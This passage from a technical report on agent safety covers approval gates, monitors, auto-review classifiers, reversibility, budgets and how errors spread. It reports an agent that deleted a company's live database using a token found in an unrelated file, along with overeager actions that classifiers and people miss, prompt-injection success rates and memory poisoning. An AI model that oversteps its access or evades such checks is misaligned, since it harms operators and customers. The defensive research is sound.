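The refund program would also approve 50 separate $48 refunds for lamps that were never broken. A limit on the daily total would reduce the loss, but such limits cover only patterns that somebody foresaw. If several agents each issue some of the refunds, a check on any one agent may miss the pattern.

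Rules based only on the type of action are especially weak when an attack uses the same type of action as the user's task. In tests of such rules, *Bounded Agents* (2026) found that 78% of the remaining failures were of this kind. If the user asks the agent to change a scheduled payment, a rule that permits such changes will also permit the attacker's change. To block it, the rule would also have to restrict the recipient or the amount.

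### How much flexibility a task needs

The main objection to all these designs is that people use agents because agents can work out what to do as they go. *Kairos* left CaMeL out of one test because CaMeL fixes its program before the task begins. The usual reply is that many business tasks, such as issuing a refund or updating an address, are too narrow to need this freedom.

The evidence for that reply is mixed. All the routine tasks in Sohail and Haider's test succeeded with the checks on. But AgentDojo also consists of ordinary errands, and CaMeL failed at most of them in the later tests. One likely reason for the difference is that the programmers who write a refund contract know what a valid refund looks like, while a general rule against acting on untrusted data also blocks a legitimate request to pay the bill in a file. Narrow tasks therefore suit these designs best when someone has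 written rules for each action.

Some newer systems let the agent adapt as it works. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), the agent writes code, sees the results and writes more, while a compiler rejects any code that could send confidential data to a forbidden destination. The agent completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL. The only attack that counted as successful planted a recommendation for another hotel in some reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user. But without a fixed plan, security depends entirely on the compiler's rules.

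A company can also divide a task between the two approaches. The login agent could edit and test code freely in a sandbox that has no deployment credential, then request deployment through a contract that names the service and version. The program behind the contract could rerun the tests and reject any version that fails. It would still deploy a harmful change that passes the tests, unless a reviewer catches the change first.

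## Checking actions before they take effect

Someone or something has to judge whether a new version of the login module is any good, because rules written in advance can't settle that. A company can arrange this in three ways. The agent can wait for a person to approve each action (an approval gate), wait for a second model to review each action, or carry on while a monitor watches and raises an alarm if something looks wrong.

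### Delay, cost and damage

The table below compares the arrangements for a task of 200 actions. The times for a person come from an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), in which participants took a median of 16 to 39 seconds per decision, depending on how much information they saw. The other times are assumptions: two seconds for each review by a model, and one minute to stop an agent after its first harmful action. The damage figure uses the earlier example of an agent that corrupts ten customer accounts a second, at a cost of $2 each.

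| Arrangement | What waits | Delay over 200 actions | Damage before intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | The agent, for a person | 54 minutes to over 2 hours, if the person is always available | None, if the person refuses the first bad action |
| A second model reviews each action | The agent, for a program | About 7 minutes | None, if the model blocks the first bad action |
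| A monitor reads along | Nothing | None | $1,200, if the monitor notices the problem |

If a check misses the bad action, only the agent's access limits the damage, whichever arrangement the company uses.

Reviewing with a second model also takes computing power. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports that judging every step with another language model costs more than running the agent. A light first check can greatly reduce this cost. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's classifiers, which detect policy violations in its models' output. These classifiers once added 23% to computing costs but now add about 1%, because a light check covers all traffic and a heavier one covers only what looks risky.

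*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* describes monitors that check an agent's steps as it runs. They take microseconds per step and caught 71% of failures, with a false-alarm budget of 5%. But someone has to sort through the alarms. If 20 of 1,000 runs fail and 5% of the healthy ones set off an alarm, the monitor catches about 14 failures and raises 49 false alarms. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that security analysts already miss important warnings among thousands of alerts a day. They also mention an agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

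### Why 93% is not an error rate

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, up from an earlier 93%. Since most requests are harmless, neither figure shows how often users make a mistake.

When harmful requests are rare, the overall approval rate shows little about whether users catch them. Suppose 5 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and users approve 91.7% of the harmless ones, as Hossain and colleagues' participants did with an ordinary prompt. A user who catches all five harmful requests approves 91.2% of requests overall, while a user who catches none approves 91.7%. Researchers therefore have to plant harmful requests to find out how many get through.

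Other evidence suggests more strongly that people approve out of habit. Claude Code's users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. In a study of 16 people for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also found that software practitioners click through familiar prompts when they are short of time, so repeated approval may not mean that they trust the agent.

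Many approval prompts give people little information for judging an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most products show only the raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short, routine-looking command that runs a setup script whose code the prompt doesn't show.

Users can also reduce the number of prompts. The sandbox that cut Claude Code's prompts by 84% replaces them with limits on what the agent can do, but other shortcuts remove the check without replacing it. Anthropic found that 43% of active command-line users had rules that let Claude run any program in a language such as Python without asking, which amounts to letting it run almost anything.

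Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that full automatic approval rose from roughly 20% of sessions among newer users to over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is one uninterrupted stretch of work by the agent. But the median turn lasts only about 45 seconds, which leaves a person little time to notice a problem.

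### Experiments with planted requests

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model reviews commands, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

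Hossain and colleagues' 80 participants did better, refusing 45% of harmful requests even with an ordinary prompt. But reviewing requests was their only job, and half of the requests were harmful, so they had good reason to be suspicious.

Some of those requests looked harmless on their own. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing what the agent did earlier. When participants saw the user's original instruction and a full log, they approved 32.5% of harmful requests instead of 55%. When the interface also connected the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, they approved 24.2%, though this further improvement could be due to chance. The extra information slowed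 decisions, and participants refused slightly more harmless requests.

Letting people set rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

| Arrangement | Excess actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time per person |
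|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| Model approves some actions and refers the rest to the person | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| Person sets a rule for each type of action in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

Participants who set rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. The reviewing model had referred all seven excess actions to the participants, who let 46% of them through. A model that is good at spotting doubtful actions therefore adds little protection if it refers them to someone who approves them. However, some of the excess actions were not serious, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which most people were happy for the agent to do.

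### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes for an action:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run at once. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run at once, because developers can review them later in the version history.
3. A classifier, itself a language model, reviews everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services.

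The classifier first decides quickly whether to allow an action, and is told to block it if in doubt. If it flags the action, it reasons at length before making a final decision. The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones, which went beyond what the user had authorised. With the second check, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of overeager ones. Anthropic accepted the extra misses so that the agent could work without constant interruptions.

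The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to get an action approved, and hostile text on a web page can't reach the classifier directly. However, the classifier has less context. If the agent tries to cancel a job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up.

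After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode brings in the user. If the agent is running without a user, the program stops.

Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers on 14 August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is the default on every plan from version 2.1.283. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

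### Codex's auto-review

In OpenAI's Codex, actions inside the sandbox run without review. When the agent requests an action outside it, such as using a blocked network connection, a separate agent decides whether to allow it. This reviewer doesn't expand the sandbox, and only takes over decisions that would otherwise go to the user.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect of auto-review with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the automatic reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. After the refusals, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Without auto-review, it would have asked the user 720 times.

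In tests with artificial examples, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions. This rate can't be compared directly with auto mode's 83%, which comes from real sessions at Anthropic. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers misled the reviewer and that it offers no guarantee of security.

OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, says the reviewer sees tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer therefore has more context than Anthropic's classifier, but is also exposed to any hostile text in the tool results. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer also checks the retry and may refuse it again.

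Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's auto-review. It is hard to tell from this result how much auto mode helped, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against recent Claude models without it. Auto-review appears to make more difference, since 19.03% of attempts succeeded when Codex had full access.

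### A thousand commands

Anthropic's published rates give an idea of what to expect from a long session. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands, of which five are overeager and 995 are harmless. Auto mode blocks 0.4% of the harmless commands:

995 × 0.004 ≈ 4 needless stops

Each one usually costs only a retry. Auto mode also catches about four of the five overeager commands. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is:

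1 − 0.83⁵ ≈ 61%

The miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%, which corresponds to a 39% to 83% chance of at least one miss.

The misses may also not be independent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. If the same vague instruction leads to all five overeager commands, the classifier may misread it every time. In the extreme case, it misses either all five or none, and the chance that anything gets through falls to 17%. The average number of misses is 0.85 whether or not the misses are independent.

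Adding a person may not fix this, because people and models can miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands, but only six (about 5%) of the 116 that auto mode missed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

The miss rate also depends heavily on the task. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which auto mode missed 81% of overeager actions. It still missed 70% when the researchers counted only the kinds of action the classifier is supposed to review. Most real work is less ambiguous, but a company that gives its agents vague instructions should expect more than 17% of overeager actions to get through.

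### Which actions should wait

A check is worth its cost when the harm it prevents, on average, is greater than the cost of carrying it out. If an action is harmful with probability p, the check catches a share d of harmful actions, each harmful action does damage H, and each check costs c, then the action should wait when:

p × d × H > c

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and a person paid $60 an hour spends 30 seconds checking each action, at a cost of $0.50 per check. If that person catches 13.6% of harmful actions, as the testers did, checking is worth the cost only when a harmful action would cause more than about $3,700 in damage. If the person catches 76%, as Hossain and colleagues' participants did with their best interface, the threshold falls to about $660. For a model that catches 89% and costs one cent per check, it is about $11. Needless refusals, which this calculation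 ignores, would raise all three thresholds.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposes more intensive checking for some agents than others, based on three factors:

- Stakes are how serious a failure could be. They are high for an agent that handles sensitive data, for example, and low for one that schedules meetings.
- Reversibility is how easily someone can undo the action. Payments, deletions and sent messages count as irreversible.
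- Affordances are what the agent's design lets it do, such as choose its own tools or remember things between sessions. They determine how far a failure could reach.

Partnership on AI wants automated monitors to follow agents as they work and either stop them or call a person. It also wants checks before actions and across several steps, because no single check catches everything. The table below applies its three factors to the company with the login module. The last column shows one reasonable way to divide the work.

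| Action | Stakes | Reversible? | Reach | Wait or run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run tests | Low | Yes | The sandbox | Run |
| Edit the login module | Low | Yes, from the version history | One project | Run; a person reviews the finished change |
| Install a new package | Medium | Partly, since its code may already have run | The sandbox and the package mirror | Wait for a second model |
| Cut a suspicious connection | High during an attack | Yes | One connection | Run; a person reviews it afterwards |
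| Deploy to customers' servers | High | Partly, since the old version won't repair damaged accounts | All customers | Wait for a person |
| Email all customers | High | No | All customers | Wait for a person |
| Delete the customer database | Very high | Only if backups survive | All customers | Impossible with the agent's credential |

The company also has to decide what happens when nobody answers an approval request. AWS warns that agents can stall indefinitely if these requests have no time limit. A deployment request can safely expire, leaving the old version in place while the agent does other work.

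Few actions would need to wait for a person under such a scheme. Anthropic used Claude to estimate that only 0.8% of the tool calls made through its public service were irreversible, which would mean eight approval prompts per 1,000 actions. Claude had limited information, and a company would also want approval for some actions that it could undo only at great expense.

### Human gates or hard limits

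Hard limits work even when nobody is paying attention, and they spare people from approving harmless commands. Requiring a person's approval can also be unfair to that person. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue that people can oversee an agent only if they understand it, can see what it is doing, have real control over it and can step in soon enough. Otherwise, they may take the blame for failures they had little chance of preventing.

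But Srikumar and Nguyen argue that agents also need monitoring, because a company can't write limits for problems it hasn't foreseen. A person may also have information that the agent and the reviewing model lack, such as whether customers are ready for a change to the login module. The EU's AI Act will also require some companies to ensure that people can oversee high-risk systems effectively.

The experiments support using hard limits and a second model for ordinary commands, where people did worst. People seem more useful for judging plans and a few serious actions, if they have enough information to understand the consequences. Passi and Singh likewise recommend pausing only at chosen points, because constant interruptions would overwhelm the user.

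Even these rarer checks may become less effective as agents improve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the "irony of automation", in which the more capable a system is, the less prepared people are to step in when it fails. None of the experiments tested people who see only a few well-explained requests, nearly all of them harmless. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to be the main danger in that situation.

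## Making actions reversible and rationing them

An agent has less need to wait for approval if someone can easily undo what it did. In *GoEX*, an early paper on this approach, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that an agent should act first and let its user keep or reverse the result, because people can often judge a result more easily than the code that will produce it. For irreversible actions, such as sending an email, they proposed "damage confinement", which in their system mostly meant withholding credentials for services that the user's request didn't mention. A company can also ration risky actions, letting an agent take only a few before someone checks them.

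### Which actions someone can undo

There are three basic classes of action:

- Someone can put everything back after a reversible action, such as an edit to a private file that has a saved copy.
- A compensable action has a second action that offsets it, usually at some cost. A refund offsets a charge, and a cancellation offsets a hotel booking but may incur a fee.
- Nothing can recall or offset an irreversible action, such as publishing a password or deleting the only copy of a file.

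Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, add a class for actions that change nothing and another for actions that are hard to recover from, because undoing them takes another person's help or an unknown amount of work. They call an action fully restorable only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, whoever took the action can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

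Of 536 tools that agents can use through MCP, about 62% were classed as changing nothing, 6% as restorable, 3% as compensable, 7% as hard to recover from and 21% as irreversible. These shares are rough because AI helped draft the labels, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of them, again with AI suggestions, only half stayed the same and nearly all the others moved to a more serious class. Anthropic's much lower estimate of 0.8% is the share of tool calls that are irreversible, not the share of available tools.

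The same action can also belong to different classes in different circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web pages, closed the tab and reopened it. Unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a rich-text editor came back in none of them. A list that sorts tools by name alone will therefore misclassify some actions.

### Dry runs, copies and snapshots

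In a dry run, a program lists the changes a command would make without making them. Before the 48,218 files were deleted, a dry run would have listed 55,550 deletions, although only 7,332 of those files belonged to the old mirror. Comparing the two numbers would have exposed the mistake. But a dry run is possible only if the program offers one, and the agent had written this script itself, so it would have had to include that option.

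*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command inside the container and reports what changed. If the approver allows the changes, they stay in the container. Otherwise, the system discards the container and starts a new one from the snapshot. Restoring the snapshot can't recall data that has left the container, so the system blocks outgoing connections and reports any attempts to make one.

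Taking a snapshot before every action can be slow. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) found that E2B took 1,072 milliseconds to save a sandbox and 425 to restore it. Over 200 actions, saving alone would add more than three and a half minutes. Their own system stores only what has changed since the last snapshot. Saving takes about 11 milliseconds and overlaps with the time the model spends on its next action, and restoring takes about two.

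Using a snapshot also requires knowing when to restore it. The system in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) restores the snapshot if a command reports an error and discards it if the command succeeds. A script that deletes the wrong files without an error counts as a success, so the system would discard the snapshot that could have recovered the files.

Restoring a snapshot can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when someone edits a file after the agent has changed it. Restoring the old file erased the later edit every time. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, removed only the agent's change when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When both edits changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

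Snapshots don't cover the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that an engineer can always roll back the text an agent is working from, but only some of its effects on other systems. Rolling back one without the other can cause new harm, because the agent no longer has an accurate record of what it has done. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites demonstrations in which restoring an agent led to a double payment. The data company Rubrik sells a "rewind" feature for changes that agents make to files and databases, but one of its managers says in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake* (2026) that bank transfers and actions outside the company are harder to undo.

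### Database transactions and delayed deletion

A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Until the program commits the transaction, it can roll back every change. Patil and colleagues' system can hold a transaction open until the user has checked the result. This guarantees that the changes can be undone, but other users may have to wait for the database. The system can instead commit at once and have the model write an operation to reverse the changes. This is faster, but the reversal may not work.

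An engineer also needs to check when a tool commits its changes. A database tool that Waghmare and Sufi tested committed each change before it returned a result, so a later rollback command had nothing to undo.

With delayed deletion, a service first hides the data, then erases it after a set period, such as 48 hours. This takes extra storage, but it gives people days rather than seconds to stop the erasure. If someone notices an unwanted deletion within that period, the only harm is the interruption while the data was hidden.

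### A saga that fails at the third step

A shop can't handle an order in one transaction because no single database covers its warehouse, its card company and its courier. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga in 1987 for long jobs of this kind. A saga splits the job into steps and pairs each one with a compensating step. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating steps for the completed steps in reverse order.

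Suppose an agent sells a $48 lamp. It reserves the lamp, charges the customer's card, ships the parcel and notifies the customer. The courier refuses the parcel.

| Step | Compensating step | After the failure | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve | Release the lamp | Runs second | Another customer may have seen "out of stock" and left |
| Charge | Refund $48 | Runs first | Two entries on the customer's statement, and perhaps a card fee |
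| Ship | Recall the parcel | Not needed, as the courier never took it | Nothing |
| Notify | Send a correction | Not needed, as the agent never sent the message | Nothing |

If the agent had notified the customer before shipping, the customer would have read a false message, and a correction couldn't undo that. Irreversible steps should therefore come last where possible.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents software that enforces this order by holding irreversible actions until the rest of the job has succeeded. In tests on jobs that should have ended without sending an email, ordinary sagas sent 400 of 500 emails, while Atomix sent none and still delivered all 500 valid ones. Atomix adds only microseconds to each tool call, but the agent can't use the reply to an email that is still being held. The method also depends on correctly identifying which actions are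 irreversible. When the researchers deliberately misclassified the emails, 300 of 500 were sent. And if a job has two irreversible steps, the second can still fail after the first has gone through.

A different problem arises if the courier accepts the parcel but its confirmation gets lost. The shop then gives away a lamp if the agent refunds the customer, and may ship two if the agent tries again.

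*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents using two small language models handle a lost confirmation of an action. The agents completed 83.5% of trials when nothing went wrong. When a confirmation went missing, they recovered in only 46.7% of the trials they could otherwise complete. Agents that simply retried the action duplicated it in 53% of all trials. Commercial models showed a similar gap.

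An idempotency key is a label that stays the same when an agent repeats a request, which lets the service recognise the repeat and avoid acting twice. Agents using these keys recovered every time on the three tasks whose services supported them. On five tasks with no protection against duplicates, retrying repeated the action in every trial.

### Agents that undo their own work

Some recent systems build undo into the agent. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services. According to *POLAR* (2026), one of these agents records the actions taken so far and reverses them if a measure of the fault's severity shows that a repair has made things worse. STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents, though that result reflects its whole design, not just the undo.

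*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) leaves most of the undoing to an ordinary program, which logs every tool call and runs compensating actions if something fails. In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the first two had to be cancelled. RAC succeeded in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none of three with GPT-5.4. Agents without RAC failed every time with both models, even with instructions on how to recover. Three runs are too few to compare the models, but they show that even a short rollback can fail.

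RAC also treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensating action for that tool. This default is dangerous because irreversible actions have no compensating action. Waghmare and Sufi's software treats an unknown tool as irreversible, which causes more interruptions but is safer.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery under harsher conditions, with a 30% chance of a fault at each tool call. Atomix completed 57% of customer-service tasks without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes, while most other methods did so for 0–7%. Restoring a saved state and replaying the work did about as well, at 53%, but in the other test it let 200 of the 500 invalid emails go out.

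There is little evidence about recovery outside such tests. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back. None reported how often recovery succeeded after data was corrupted, or what resources it required.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, the company that lost its live database in nine seconds, makes software for car rental firms. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database on 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It found a Railway token in an unrelated file and used it to send the request that deleted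 the live data.

PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token gave access to the whole account. Railway's explanation, given in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, is that its dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the older interface that the agent used deleted the volume at once.

PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup. Crane spent Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while their customers were arriving to collect cars.

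Crane published his account on 25 April, before Railway recovered the data. He announced the recovery the next day, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said it took 30 minutes once the two were in touch. Abdelwahab says the customer has "all their data" back. Crane had publicly contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so most of the delay came before the recovery began.

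Crane complained mainly that Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so one request could remove both. Abdelwahab says the request made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps off-site disaster backups for all customers. It's unclear from the two companies' statements which copy Railway restored. Either way, the agent's token could remove every recent copy that PocketOS could see, and the data survived because Railway had a copy the token couldn't erase. The case supports keeping backups where the credential for the live data can't delete them.

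But PocketOS couldn't restore that copy itself and didn't know whether it existed, so by Waghmare and Sufi's conditions the deletion was hard to recover from rather than restorable. Other customers could not count on a rescue either. Eleven days earlier, a customer had asked Railway to recover another deleted volume. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum, an employee replied that deletion through this interface was immediate and permanent. In another thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data inside a database asked for the same help as PocketOS. The reply was that the two cases were very different, because Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of a whole volume.

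Railway now delays all deletions by 48 hours, whichever interface the request comes through, and delays the deletion of backups. Crane had also criticised Railway for having no rate limit on deletions, but one would not have helped because the agent deleted only one volume.

### Budgets and rate limits

A rate limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a given period. A budget caps the total until someone renews it. Companies can apply either limit to spending, deletions, messages or the number of new agents. Waghmare and Sufi suggest letting agents take compensable actions without asking, up to a budget approved in advance. For example, a shop might let an agent issue up to $500 of refunds a day.

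Suppose a faulty agent deletes customer accounts at 10 a second, and someone notices after 90 minutes. Without a limit, it deletes 54,000 accounts. If it can delete only 20 in any one hour, it deletes 20 immediately and another 20 an hour later, so the company loses 40. At $2 an account, the damage is $80 instead of $108,000.

More generally, if the limit is q deletions an hour and the agent runs for T hours, then:

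deletions ≤ q × (whole hours in T + 1)

Even with a rate limit, the agent could delete 1,220 accounts over an unattended 60-hour weekend. A total budget of 100 deletions would stop it after four hours. The rate limit also slows legitimate work, since clearing 200 old accounts would take nine hours. A person could raise the limit for that job, which takes one decision instead of a separate approval for each of the 200 deletions.

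A limit on the number of actions fails when a single action can have a large effect. One command that deletes a table of 50,000 accounts counts as only one deletion against a limit of 20. The limit should instead count accounts, dollars or email recipients. The database, payment service or email service should do the counting, because the harness may receive only a request to run a script.

A limit for each agent also fails when there are many agents. If 200 agents can each delete 20 accounts an hour, together they can delete 4,000. Agents can also raise the total themselves by starting other agents. If one agent starts three others, and each new agent starts three more until there are four new generations, there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 agents, which together can delete 2,420 accounts an hour.

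The remedy is to give one allowance to the whole delegation tree (the first agent and every agent it has started, directly or indirectly). An agent allowed 20 deletions might give five to each of three new agents and keep five. The total stays at 20 however many agents they start in turn.

Agents that share an allowance can still overspend if they check it at the same moment. If $3 remains and 40 agents all check it before any has paid for a $3 request, together they spend $120. To prevent this, the service that tracks the allowance must deduct the cost before each request starts, then return whatever the agent doesn't use. Like a central permission check, this makes every request depend on one service.

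Budgets also limit how much work is wasted when a recovery goes wrong. Perera and colleagues tested SagaLLM, an earlier system in which a language model plans the saga, on a task that had no solution. With no limits, it replanned ten times, made 34,000 needless compensating actions and used 5 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) before stopping. The cap of one million tokens in their main tests would have stopped it much sooner. But a cap can halt a saga halfway through its compensating steps, for example after the shop has refunded the customer but before it has released the lamp, so part of the budget should be reserved for undoing the work.

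## How failures spread through long chains of agents and tools

A mistake is harder to undo once other agents have used its result. In a long chain, each step starts from the output of earlier steps, and usually nothing in a wrong output shows that it is wrong.

### Why 99% reliability is not enough

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its chance of completing t steps without an error is pᵗ. For an agent that is 99% reliable and takes 100 steps:

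0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how many steps a model can take before its chance of success falls to s:

t = ln(s) / ln(p)

A small gain in the reliability of each step allows a much longer chain. A chain has an even chance of success at 69 steps if each step is 99% reliable, and at 693 steps if each is 99.9% reliable.

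The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody repairs them, but neither is usually true. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total. Models that answered without reasoning first made more mistakes when the researchers planted wrong answers earlier in the conversation. Models that reasoned first largely avoided this effect, and one version of GPT-5 completed over 2,100 steps in a single turn.

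When errors depend on each other, the average error rate is a poor guide to how many tasks will succeed. Suppose each task has 100 steps and 1% of all steps go wrong. No task succeeds if every task contains exactly one error, but 99% succeed if all the errors fall in one task out of every 100.

Correcting errors immediately also makes a long chain more likely to succeed. If software catches and corrects 90% of them, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to about 90%. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model that worked through MD5, a procedure for computing a file's fingerprint, in 196 tool calls that depended on one another. At 99% reliability per call and without repair, such a run would succeed only 14% of the time. Having the model repeat calculations and compare the answers made its arithmetic more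 reliable.

Researchers disagree about whether an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed a constant risk, but he later concluded that the risk probably falls. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the usual data can't establish that it falls. Pooling hard tasks, which agents fail quickly, with easy ones can make the risk appear to fall even if it is constant within each task. Repeated runs of the same tasks gave some evidence that the risk rises, but that evidence depends on assumptions the data can't verify.

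### A guess passed on as fact

These formulas give the chance of an error, but not how far it spreads. Suppose a company has two customers, Northgate Foods and Northgate Fabrics. Northgate Fabrics sends an email, signed only "Northgate", asking to close its account. An intake agent guesses that the sender is Northgate Foods and enters a closing date in the wrong record. The billing agent then charges Northgate Foods an exit fee, the support agent refuses to help its staff, and the reporting agent counts it as a lost customer.

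The intake agent may have been unsure of the closing date, but the record has no field for noting that uncertainty alongside the date. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure in a chain of agents that estimated a probability. The later agents committed to a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

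The best-known study of such failures, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), presents a classification called MAST. Six experts examined runs from seven systems in which several agents work together. A language model labelled the full dataset of 1,642 traces (records of the steps in a run) with 14 kinds of failure. These fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. Misalignment between agents made up 32.3% of the failures. The intake agent's mistake would count as failing to ask for clarification, which made up 6.8%.

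These shares measure how common each failure is, but not how much it matters. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compared successful and failed runs of agents that carry out investigations. Incorrect verification, in which an agent approves a wrong result, most clearly distinguished failed runs from successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%, so a run can still succeed despite an incorrect verification.

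Hand-offs between companies are harder still, because the receiving agent can't look up what the sender knew. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), these boundaries worsen two of the failures listed in MAST: not asking for clarification and departing from the assigned task.

### Files and memory that outlive the task

Before anyone notices the mistake, the support agent saves a note that Northgate Foods is leaving and should get no special offers. An employee later corrects the customer record but doesn't know about the note. The following month, a new run of the support agent reads the note and follows it.

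Most experiments on this route use planted attacks, but an honest mistake can spread the same way. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) tested whether misleading content from one session would affect the agent in a new one. Without web search, the content affected the agent in 17.8% to 75.6% of cases on average, depending on how the user had asked it to save the session. *AgentCanary* (2026) found that poisoned memory worked against most of the models it tested, apparently because they accepted whatever they retrieved without checking it.

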